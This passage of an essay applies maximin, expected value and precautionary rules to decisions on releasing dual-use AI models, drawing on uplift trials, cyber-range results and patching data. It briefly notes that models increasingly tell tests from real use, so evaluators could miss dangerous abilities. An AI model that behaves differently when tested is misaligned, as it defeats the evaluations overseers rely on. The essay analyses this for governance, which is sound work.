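# Maximin, precaution and ambiguity aversion in deciding whether to release AI models that could help attackers

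## The release decision, and why the choice of rule matters

A release decision is a developer's choice about who may use a newly trained AI model, when, and under what restrictions. The choice is hardest with dual-use models, whose abilities can serve both harm and protection. A model that finds software flaws can help a company patch its products or a criminal break into them, and one that explains laboratory work can help a vaccine researcher or somebody trying to grow a pathogen. Developers have to decide even though they can rarely estimate either kind of help precisely, and decision theorists disagree about how to choose without those estimates. Some proposed rules give extra weight to the worst outcome or to harms of unknown probability, so two developers with the same model and test results can reach opposite decisions if they follow different rules.

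### What a developer chooses between

Publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, lets anyone copy it, and the developer can never recall the copies. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor how people use the model and cut off their access. A developer can also stage the release, giving the model to selected defenders first and everyone else later, or withhold the model altogether.

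Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, criticise the safety frameworks of the leading laboratories for reducing the release decision to a yes-or-no question. The frameworks set levels of capability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back, but they do not address the order and timing of access. In practice, developers have used options between full release and no release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* gave defenders of widely used software early access to Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's model Astra can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that the company still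 planned a broad release, with the strongest of those abilities open only to a limited group of testers.

The decision-maker in the theory is usually a company executive. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes a recommendation, the top leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the outcome. These people's interests may differ somewhat from society's. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) defines a private laboratory's payoff as its profit minus the share of the harm it bears, which can rank the options differently from a count of everyone's gains and losses. The payoffs in the example below count everyone's gains and losses.

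### Offensive and defensive uplift

Offensive uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that an attacker gains from a model, and defensive uplift is the extra ability to prevent or limit harm that a defender gains from it. Claude Mythos Preview provided evidence of both. Landolt and colleagues report that it was the first model to complete every stage of a simulated break-in to a computer network in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Before the public could use the model, Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser.

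Both quantities are differences because a release decision can affect only the difference. If an attacker can get a comparable model elsewhere tomorrow, withholding this one delays the attacker by a day. Researchers estimate the difference with uplift studies, controlled trials in which one group works with the model and another works without it. Developers also use this comparison in their thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one threshold for weapons of mass destruction and one for hacking, both of which depend on "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)".

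But "without the model" can mean several things. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) likewise starts from a world in which attackers make no significant use of AI. Such baselines are better for tracking how much AI as a whole has changed the danger than for deciding on one release, since a model that merely matched three rivals already on sale would still show a large uplift over 2021, and withholding it would achieve little. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) allows for other baselines, such as a more restricted release of the same model. OpenAI addresses the problem in a separate clause, under which it may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable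 ones, provided that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that OpenAI admits the change publicly, and that it stays more protective than the rival.

For a release decision, the natural baseline is what each actor could do if the developer withheld the model, which differs from actor to actor. Commey assumes that an actor without access finds an adequate substitute (another model or method that gives roughly the same capability) at a random time, at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that the actor still lacks one after *t* years is e^(−λt), so if the model is worth *q* to that actor, immediate release adds q·e^(−λt) to the actor's expected capability at that date. Commey assumes, rather than measures, baseline rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. At one year, the gain from release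 is 39 per cent of *q* for the adversaries and 50 per cent for the defenders. Opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other route to a substitute, gain nearly all of *q*. On these assumptions, withholding holds back amateurs most, state agencies least and defenders somewhere in between, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much damage amateurs do.

Equal amounts of uplift to attackers and defenders do not cancel out either. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. In the game that Landolt and colleagues analyse, giving both sides the same model leaves that imbalance in place and can make the defender worse off, whereas releasing it early to the defender alone creates a protective gap. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argues that developers often set access by looking at a capability's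 harmful uses, without checking systematically whether defenders could safely adopt it. Developers who do this are only guessing how much the capability would help defenders.

### Risk, ambiguity and ignorance

In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, Stefánsson breaks a decision problem into options, states of the world that the chooser does not control, and the outcome of each option in each state. How hard the problem is depends on which of these the chooser knows.

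A gambler at a European roulette wheel faces risk, because the possible states and their probabilities are known. The ball lands on number 5, for example, with probability 1/37. Someone betting on a football match faces ambiguity, because they can list the possible results, but no one has good figures for the probabilities, which depend on things like players' tempers and fitness. Ambiguity is often called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk in 1921. Solar geoengineering, Stefánsson's third example, involves ignorance (which Stefánsson calls unawareness), because there are plausibly outcomes that no one has thought of yet.

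Ambiguity comes in degrees. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, uses "bounded uncertainty" for cases in which people know only that a probability lies within some range. A range of 1.99 to 2 per cent is practically the same as risk, which involves a known probability, while a range of 1 to 99 per cent leaves people knowing almost nothing about the probability.

Release decisions mostly fall between those extremes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, note that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies could describe the bad outcome but could not estimate its probability. Developers also face some ignorance, because their list of possible outcomes may lack the one that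 matters. OpenAI regards novel cyber operations as generally the most serious kind, partly because they are unpredictable, and it treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

More testing can turn ignorance into ambiguity and ambiguity into risk, which is a reason to wait. But waiting also has downsides, and Sunstein points out that estimating them often requires the very information that is missing. Bengio and colleagues describe the policymaker's version of this problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and acting late may leave society exposed.

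Some economists deny that ambiguity exists. Milton Friedman, following the statistician L. J. Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event, because we can infer the numbers from their choices. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, yet the dogs still face uncertainty. His answer seems right, since a number inferred from behaviour may have no evidence behind it. But it does not settle whether acting on a best guess is a mistake, which is what defenders of the different rules really disagree about. Sunstein also concedes that uncertainty without any bounds is rare in regulation, so the important case is the band, where the probability is known only to lie within a range.

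### Expected value

The rule from which the others depart is to choose the option with the highest expected value: the average of an option's outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the formula as

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P_A(o) is the probability of *o* if one chooses act A, and U(o) is the utility of *o*, a number for how good it is. Philosophers accordingly speak of expected utility. A second Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry (2022), on the theory's rivals, describes it as the prevailing account of instrumental rationality and counts imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to it.

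The expected utility rule depends on how large the payoffs are as well as on their order. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker faces a 60 per cent chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry without an umbrella is worth 10. Taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 4. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella now scores higher, by 4.4 to 4. So anyone who applies the rule to a release decision must be able to say roughly how many times worse one outcome is than another.

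### One example for all the rules

The figures below are invented. A developer has three options for a model. Attackers gain more from release than defenders do in state A, but less in state B.

| Option | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | −100 | +40 |
| Staged release | −30 | +20 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 |

Staging shrinks the loss in state A because selected defenders have had time to prepare, and it halves the gain in state B because most defenders have to wait. The bottom row contains zeros because each payoff is measured relative to withholding the model. What defenders lose by withholding therefore appears as the 40 that the developer forgoes in state B. This convention doesn't affect how the options rank by expected value, which depends only on the differences between them, but it can affect rankings based on the worst case, which depend on which outcomes are set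 to zero.

Let *p* be the probability of state A. The evidence places *p* between 0.05 and 0.30 and no more exactly than that. The expected values are:

- public release: −100p + 40(1 − p) = 40 − 140p
- staged release: −30p + 20(1 − p) = 20 − 50p
- withholding: 0

At the midpoint of the range, p = 0.175, these come to 15.5, 11.25 and 0. A developer who maximises expected value releases the model to everyone.

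That result depends on the value chosen for *p*. Public release beats staged release only when 40 − 140*p* exceeds 20 − 50*p*, which means *p* must be below 2/9, or about 0.222, a value inside the range. An analyst who settled on *p* = 0.25 from the same evidence that led another to 0.175 would get 5 for public release and 7.5 for staged release. Withholding never comes first, since staged release has a positive expected value for any *p* below 0.4.

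Much therefore depends on the midpoint, which the evidence did not supply. The usual defence is that, with no reason to favour any part of the range, one should treat every part as equally likely. The average is then 0.175, and only the average matters because the expected values are linear in *p*. Sunstein calls this principle "essentially arbitrary" because having no reason to think the possibilities unequally likely is not a reason to think them equally likely. A defender of expected value can reply that the developer must do something, and that any choice between public and staged release amounts to a bet on whether *p* is above or below 2/9.

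Other rules avoid the bet. A developer using maximin ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, which here is withholding the model. A developer using maxmin expected utility considers the whole range for *p* and chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest, which here is staged release. The three rules therefore lead to three different decisions, even when developers agree on every fact in the table.

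The rules also differ in what a developer has to know to apply them. Expected value requires a list of outcomes, a size for every payoff, and a single figure for *p*. Maxmin expected utility requires the same list and payoffs but only the two ends of a range for *p*, so the developer has to justify why one end is 0.30 rather than 0.20 or 0.50. Maximin requires no probabilities and only a ranking of the payoffs, but its result depends heavily on which outcomes the developer lists, because a single far-fetched catastrophe can determine the decision.

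A developer who follows any version of the precautionary principle must decide two things that are not in the table: how bad a harm has to be to count as serious, and how much evidence makes it a credible threat. Under the strong version, whoever proposes an activity may have to show that it is safe, so the developer must also know what would count as showing that, which is not in the table either.

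## How wide the estimates of offensive and defensive uplift are

Any rule that uses probabilities needs evidence about uplift. In biology, researchers have measured it directly in one large laboratory trial. In cybersecurity, most published numbers describe what a model can do by itself, or how many flaws a company found while using it. Estimating uplift from those numbers requires several assumptions.

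### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and split them into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks, three of which form the core of a procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

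Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 people without them (6.6 per cent), a ratio of 0.79. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models is 6.6 per cent, access to a model could have lowered a novice's chance of finishing by 5 percentage points or raised it by nearly 11.

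The interval is this wide because almost all the participants failed. Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect.

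Other results from the trial suggest a small benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, and model users were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis of the tasks estimated the ratio for a typical task at 1.42 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers added this analysis because so few people had finished, and it deserves less trust than the comparison they planned in advance. Still, they take it as a sign that improvements of more than about 2.6 times are unlikely.

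That ceiling applies to mid-2025 models used by people with four hours' training on them. Both the models and their users have probably improved since. In the trial, 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded an image to a model, and the models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, where newer specialised tools make far fewer errors. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, either of which could stop a real attacker. Hong and colleagues warn that their figures may not be a suitable worst-case estimate for frontier models.

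The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, finds that AI systems match or beat human experts in a growing number of fields. But the models in the 2025 trial already did well on biology benchmarks, and most of the people using them still failed at the lab work. Developers therefore can't tell from higher benchmark scores in 2026 how much more help a novice would get, and the 2025 trial is no reason to assume that the answer is still "a little".

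### Attacks on a simulated network

AISI measures hacking ability partly on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practice attacks. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

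Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network had automated protection software but no human or AI to respond to an intrusion, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no real users. Other conditions may have held the models back. AISI thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results, and since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, a serious attacker could afford to spend much more. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the result is strong evidence of capability but only indirect evidence of uplift.

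The apparent size of an advance also depends on the test. On Zero Energy, the success rate rose from zero per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation of the same two models by the security company Irregular, the rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge in the top tier. Depending on the test chosen, the increase in danger could therefore be described as zero, as about a doubling, or as a change from never succeeding to always succeeding.

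One response is to combine many tests, as the research group Epoch AI did for Claude Mythos Preview. It merged about fifteen benchmarks, most of them measuring how well a model exploits flaws, into a single index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. Some of the earlier disagreement about Mythos arose because several testers had used an early version that was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one.

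Epoch AI could not put a similar figure on Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, so the rise may partly reflect more searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

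### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Mozilla's 271 fixes to Firefox, for flaws found with Claude Mythos, are the best-known defensive result. Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes a Mozilla post saying that an earlier scan with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, led to 22 fixes. The twelvefold difference suggests that the newer model finds more flaws, but the two scans may also have differed in effort. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying it has seen no bug "that couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher", so the uplift over such a researcher is in speed.

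Anthropic's figures for Project Glasswing show far fewer flaws known to be patched than found. Anthropic reported that by late May 2026 Mythos Preview had found an estimated 23,019 flaws in open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse), including 6,202 of high or critical severity. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the company's public tally for 22 May, by which date Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws across 281 projects and knew of 97 that the projects had patched. Those 97 are 6 per cent of the disclosed flaws and 0.4 per cent of the estimated total.

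Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, finds something "fishy" in these data and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic explains part of the secrecy by citing the industry's convention of waiting 90 days after discovering a flaw before disclosing it, so that users have time to update. But the delay doesn't explain everything. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's ledger, only 0.8 per cent of the findings, and less than a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer. Anthropic blames the shortage of people to check, report and patch flaws. It adds, in passages that longform.social reproduces, that some maintainers asked for slower disclosure because they needed more time to design patches.

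Weaknesses can be repaired much faster when the people searching for them also control the code. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a British pilot in which teams from nine government organisations scanned their own public code for a month. They spent £13,000 on model use, identified 407 weaknesses and dealt with all the critical ones. How much protection a given number of discoveries provides therefore depends heavily on who receives them.

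Most studies test either attack or defence. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scored both on the same code. Six models tried to hide an exploitable bug in real maintenance work on 14 open-source libraries, and three acting as reviewers tried to find and repair it. The researchers then checked whether the exploit still worked on the reviewed code, so neither side could improve its score by overstating what it had done. The three reviewers caught 85, 88 and 91 per cent of the 1,088 valid attacks.

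These averages depend on the mix of tasks. The reviewer with the lowest average, Claude Sonnet 5, missed 2 per cent of the attacks in one type of single change but 24 per cent of those in a long stretch of project history. The share of attacks missed also depends on how a defender uses the models, since only 28 attacks, or 2.6 per cent, got past all three reviewers. *CyberDual* is useful for comparing attackers with reviewers under equal conditions, but it doesn't measure uplift for either side because it has no group of people attacking or reviewing without AI.

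### From a capability score to expected harm

Suppose a model completes 60 per cent of a set of attacks. If attackers without AI would complete 5 per cent, the uplift is 55 percentage points. If they could download another model that completes 40 per cent, the uplift is 20 points. The second baseline suits a release decision better, but it keeps changing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that recent models with public weights match closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months measured through most of 2025. An uplift figure can therefore be out of date within months of the decision that relied on it.

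The same problem affects defenders. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre reports that many frontier and near-frontier models scan code about equally well when they have a well-designed system around them. If so, a defender who loses access to the newest model may lose little, despite that model's impressive record.

A score also leaves out the skill of the person using the model. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), one source says that Mythos finds more than earlier models even with weaker instructions, which lowers the barrier for amateurs. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) puts more weight on how well people direct the models and check their output. Both views could be right, but for different tasks. A model that can carry out a whole attack by itself adds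 most for people who could not otherwise attack, and may mainly save experts time.

Testers also have to get a model to show what it can do, which they call elicitation. They choose its instructions, tools and budget, and poor choices make the model look weaker than it is. AISI got stronger results from a later version of Mythos Preview than from the version it first tested, including the first completion of both ranges it was then using. According to Bengio and colleagues, models have also become more likely to tell a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. A developer has to predict what users will get a model to do in the months after release, when they will have had far more time with it than the testers did.

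The estimates are also uncertain because tests remove obstacles that attackers would otherwise face. OpenAI found that, with safeguards on, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the disallowed requests in its jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a persistent attacker can ask again, so the safeguards may stop a smaller share of attackers than of requests. The effect of security staff and monitoring is just as hard to estimate. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, models attacked a copy of the institute's own research platform. A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of their activity as a security event, while a more advanced one recognised some of it. An attack that succeeds against one organisation could therefore fail against another with better alarms.

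Because patching is slow, a model's score for finding flaws can also overstate how much it helps defenders. By VulnCheck's count, treating every flaw found as fixed would have overstated Project Glasswing's effect on open-source software by a factor of more than a hundred.

The last step is from uplift to harm. For one type of attacker, the harm that release adds each year is roughly

added harm = N × (s₁ − s₀) × u × D,

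where N is the number of serious attempts, s₁ and s₀ are the chances of success with and without the model against a target with no active defence, u is the share of attacks that detection and patching would fail to stop, and D is the average damage. Only the term in brackets is uplift. Release may also raise N, since easier attacks attract more people.

Suppose an analyst knows each of the four factors to within a threefold range, which is optimistic given the evidence above. The result with all four at the top of their ranges would be 81 times the result with all four at the bottom. Independent errors partly cancel, and under standard assumptions the likely range narrows to about ninefold. Experts on Mythos disagree by more than that. Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos* describes views ranging from possible damage of hundreds of billions to the claim that small open models can do similar things with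 the right setup.

### Sampling error and model uncertainty

Some of this width comes from sampling error, which is the difference between a measured rate and the true rate that arises from observing a limited number of cases. More testing would reduce this error. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's ranges in 3 of 10 attempts. The 95 per cent interval for its true success rate therefore runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. Thirty successes in 100 attempts would narrow it to between 21 and 40 per cent. AISI has released a tool that keeps running an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

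Trials with people are slower and more expensive, but the same principle applies. At the success rates Hong and colleagues saw, a trial would need roughly 440 people in each group, almost six times as many as they had, to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A trial of that size would still only test novices using mid-2025 models. More trials of the same kind don't reduce model uncertainty, which is doubt about the assumptions that connect a test to the question a decision-maker cares about ("model" here means those assumptions, not the AI). Zero Energy is an example. Twelve successes in 12 runs already imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a true success rate of at least 78 per cent on that network, and 100 in 100 would raise that lower bound to 97 per cent, but neither bound applies to a network whose security team is watching.

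Different tests can reduce model uncertainty, so they are more useful to a developer than extra runs of an old test. For example, AISI could add defenders to its cyber range, and researchers could repeat the laboratory trial with current models or more practised users. But no test before release can settle the assumptions about the future, such as how many people will attempt an attack and how soon a rival will release a comparable model.

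A study's confidence interval covers only sampling error. If a developer applied a rule that uses a range of probabilities and took this interval as the whole range, they would leave out most of the uncertainty. They would have to widen the interval by judgement.

### Whether defensive uplift is better measured

Defensive results have two advantages as evidence. Mozilla and the British government teams worked on software that people use, and outsiders can check that a patch exists. Attackers rarely publish their results, so researchers have to study offence through simulations and stand-in tasks.

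Even so, defensive uplift seems to be less well measured than offensive uplift. The biology trial had a control group and the Zero Energy tests included an older model for comparison, whereas the Glasswing counts come from a campaign in which the model and the amount of searching changed together. Only one of the fifteen or so benchmarks in Epoch AI's index is explicitly about defence, and according to Epoch AI, the best models already score close to the maximum on every benchmark it knows of for finding flaws in source code. Much of the defensive evidence also comes from companies that sell the models or took part in the programme.

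The benefit of a repair is the attack it prevents, which nobody observes. Fixing a flaw that no criminal would ever have found prevents nothing, but it adds as much to the count of repaired flaws as fixing one that a criminal would have found next month, which may prevent a great deal of harm. In biology, trials with novices may also understate what defenders gain, because the people who would use a model protectively are mostly trained scientists. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise a model's mistakes and ask better questions.

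The effect on the release decision can be large. Suppose the harm attackers add and the harm defenders prevent each have a 90 per cent range whose top is nine times its bottom, with independent errors. If the central estimate of the defenders' gain is four times that of the attackers', the chance that attackers actually gain more is about 7 per cent. If it is only twice, the chance is about 23 per cent. In the earlier example, that chance is *p*, the probability of state A, and public release no longer has the highest expected value once *p* passes 22 per cent. The evidence available in December 2026 cannot distinguish a ratio of two from a ratio of four.

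## The maximin rule and Rawls's conditions for using it

A developer who cannot tell whether the chance of state A is 7 per cent or 23 per cent can still apply maximin, because it ranks options only by their worst outcomes. The main objection is that people who follow the rule ignore whatever they know about how likely the worst outcome is. Even its best-known defender, the philosopher John Rawls, thought it suitable only under special conditions.

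### Wald's rule

Let X be the set of options, S the set of possible states, and v(x, s) the payoff of option *x* in state *s*. Maximin selects the option that achieves

max over x in X of [ min over s in S of v(x, s) ].

The mathematician Abraham Wald introduced maximin into statistics in the 1940s. In *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, Sniedovich finds precursors of the rule in eighteenth-century work on measurement error, and notes that decision theorists call an option's lowest payoff its security level. In the release example, the security levels are −100 for public release, −30 for staged release and 0 for withholding, so a developer who follows maximin withholds the model.

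The calculation depends only on the order of the payoffs. The developer would still withhold if public release gained 40,000 in state B instead of 40, or if it lost 1 in state A instead of 100. This helps someone who can rank outcomes but can't measure them, but it also means no benefit to defenders, however large, can change the decision.

Sniedovich also describes a version of maximin with requirements that an option must meet in every state. An option that fails a requirement in even one state is ruled out, whatever its other merits, and if every option fails one, the problem has no solution. A developer who insisted that no release may ever help a novice build a pandemic virus would be using this version.

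### The worst state and the worst-off person

In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), Rawls applied maximin to the choice of principles for a whole society. He imagined people choosing those principles in an "original position", where they do not know their own wealth, talents or social position. Anyone there might turn out to be among the worst off, so a person using maximin would judge each possible society by how its worst-off members fare. This reasoning supports the difference principle, which holds that inequalities of wealth and authority are just only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible.

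Maximin compares states of the world, while the difference principle compares people. They coincide in the original position because each "state" there is a place in society that the chooser might occupy, but they can diverge in a release decision. Suppose the gain of 20 from staged release in state B combines a gain of 30 for the selected defenders with a loss of 10 for everyone left out. A developer applying maximin to the totals would count state B as a good outcome, whereas someone applying the difference principle would want to know who bears the loss.

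Under public release, the worst off are probably organisations that patch slowly, such as a hospital with old equipment that faces amateur attackers with a new tool on the day it comes out. Under staged release, the worst off may be a volunteer who maintains a widely used code library and has no early access. An attacker who finds a substitute for the model can search the library for flaws before the volunteer can. The hospital may depend on that library, and if the developer withholds the model, the hospital remains exposed to attackers who already have other tools. The hospital could therefore be the worst off under all three options, and the difference principle would then favour whichever option leaves it least badly off. A developer could also improve the staged option by giving early access to volunteer maintainers and hospital suppliers.

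But helping the worst off can mean doing less good overall. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, imagines a doctor with enough antibiotic for one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. On Harsanyi's reading, the difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, although the other patient would benefit far more. The same conflict arises in allocating places in an early-access programme, because giving a place to a browser maker can protect many more people than giving it to a small clinic.

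Rawls replies to cases of this kind that his principle applies to the basic institutions of society and was never meant for sharing out particular goods. If that reply answers Harsanyi's example of the doctor, it also means that the principle doesn't settle a single release decision. A developer still has good reason to ask who would be worst off, because adding up everyone's gains and losses can hide large losses to people who had no say.

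### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

Rawls wrote that maximin is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". Borrowing from the economist William Fellner, he listed three features of a situation that make the rule plausible:

- The chooser has no reliable estimates of the probabilities.
- The chooser cares very little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
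- The rejected options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

The case for maximin is strongest when a situation meets all three conditions to the highest degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* says Rawls later gave the lack of probabilities only a minor role and relied mainly on the other two conditions. The entry also stresses that people in the original position choose once and for all. Withholding a model is the easiest choice to reverse, and publishing its weights is irreversible, so by that standard publishing them calls for much more caution than offering the model on the developer's own servers.

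In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions to reformulate the precautionary principle, which broadly recommends guarding against serious harm before anyone has proved it will happen. In an example of his that Sunstein quotes, option A leads to either $100 or being shot, option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and nobody knows the probabilities. Most people would choose B, since an extra $50 matters little compared with the danger of being shot.

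According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, Gardiner's principle also requires the feared outcome to be realistic. The philosopher Hopster notes that one writer calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement".

The principle is attractive partly because it gives people something definite to argue about. Gardiner (2010), in *Ethics and climate change*, suggests that many disputes about precaution are really about whether the conditions hold. But this can be hard to judge. Gardiner offered genetically modified crops as a case that fits, and Sunstein thinks that example now looks badly out of date. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) makes the more basic objection that a handful of different safety practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's single principle does.

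### Whether an AI release meets the conditions

The example partly meets Rawls's condition on knowledge of probabilities. The developer has poor evidence about the probability of state A, but does know that it lies between 0.05 and 0.30. Rawls allows for knowledge that is "at best extremely insecure", and the evidence on biological uplift may be that weak. He adds that people should be especially sceptical of probability calculations when they have to justify a fundamental decision to others, which applies to a developer whose release would expose millions of strangers to danger.

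Whether the rejected options are intolerable depends on the harm they could lead to. A pandemic caused by an engineered virus would plainly be intolerable. A wave of data thefts would be expensive, but most victims would recover. The condition also has to hold for every option the developer rejects. If the developer could tolerate the loss of 30 from staged release but not the loss of 100 from public release, Rawls's reasoning rules out public release but gives no reason to prefer withholding the model to staged release.

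The developer could then set a floor, say at −50, and choose the option with the highest expected value among those that never fall below it. At the midpoint of the range for *p*, that option is staged release, which scores 11.25 against 0. Many people seem to reason this way. Sunstein cites experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer in which most participants, asked how to distribute goods, chose to maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, rather than maximise the average alone or follow the difference principle.

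The condition that the chooser cares little for further gains is the hardest to meet. Withholding the model guarantees 0, and releasing it could yield 40. Society can do without that gain if it represents slightly better office software, but the defenders who want the tool care a great deal about it if it represents flaws repaired in hospitals and power stations.

Gardiner would measure such gains by their importance rather than their price. Suppose people could avert a climate catastrophe, and guarantee everyone a decent life, by delaying the growth of luxury goods for two years. The cost in dollars might be enormous, but nobody would lose anything vital. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred instead interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain of the kind on offer can outweigh them. That may be true when the risk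 is a pandemic and the gain is faster research. It's much less convincing in cybersecurity, where releasing a model might enable one attack that closes a hospital and prevent another, so the gains and losses are of the same kind.

A narrow precaution meets the condition more easily. A developer who releases a model but blocks detailed instructions for building viruses gives up only the value of those instructions, which few users need. Flaw-finding is harder to restrict this way because attackers and defenders both need the model to look for the same flaws. Rawls's conditions therefore support filters on dangerous biology much more strongly than withholding a flaw-finding model from everyone.

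Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, doubt that the conditions apply to real policy at all. Rawls could stipulate a single chooser, clear options and complete ignorance. Climate policy involves many governments with different interests, nobody knows in enough detail what a working carbon-free energy system would look like, and the remedies have serious risks of their own. A release decision is simpler because one company makes it and can list its options. But "withholding" is vague until the company says how long it will last, and a rival can undo its effect by releasing a similar model, much as polluting industries can escape strict rules by moving abroad.

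### Harsanyi's objection

In Harsanyi's best-known case against maximin, someone in New York has two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in the city, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago that requires taking a plane. The worst outcome of choosing the Chicago job is death in a crash, so anyone following maximin must stay in New York, however safe the flight or good the job.

Harsanyi gives no figures, but it's easy to supply some. Let the dull job be worth 10, the excellent job 100, and death −100,000. If the chance of a crash is *q*, the expected value of choosing Chicago is

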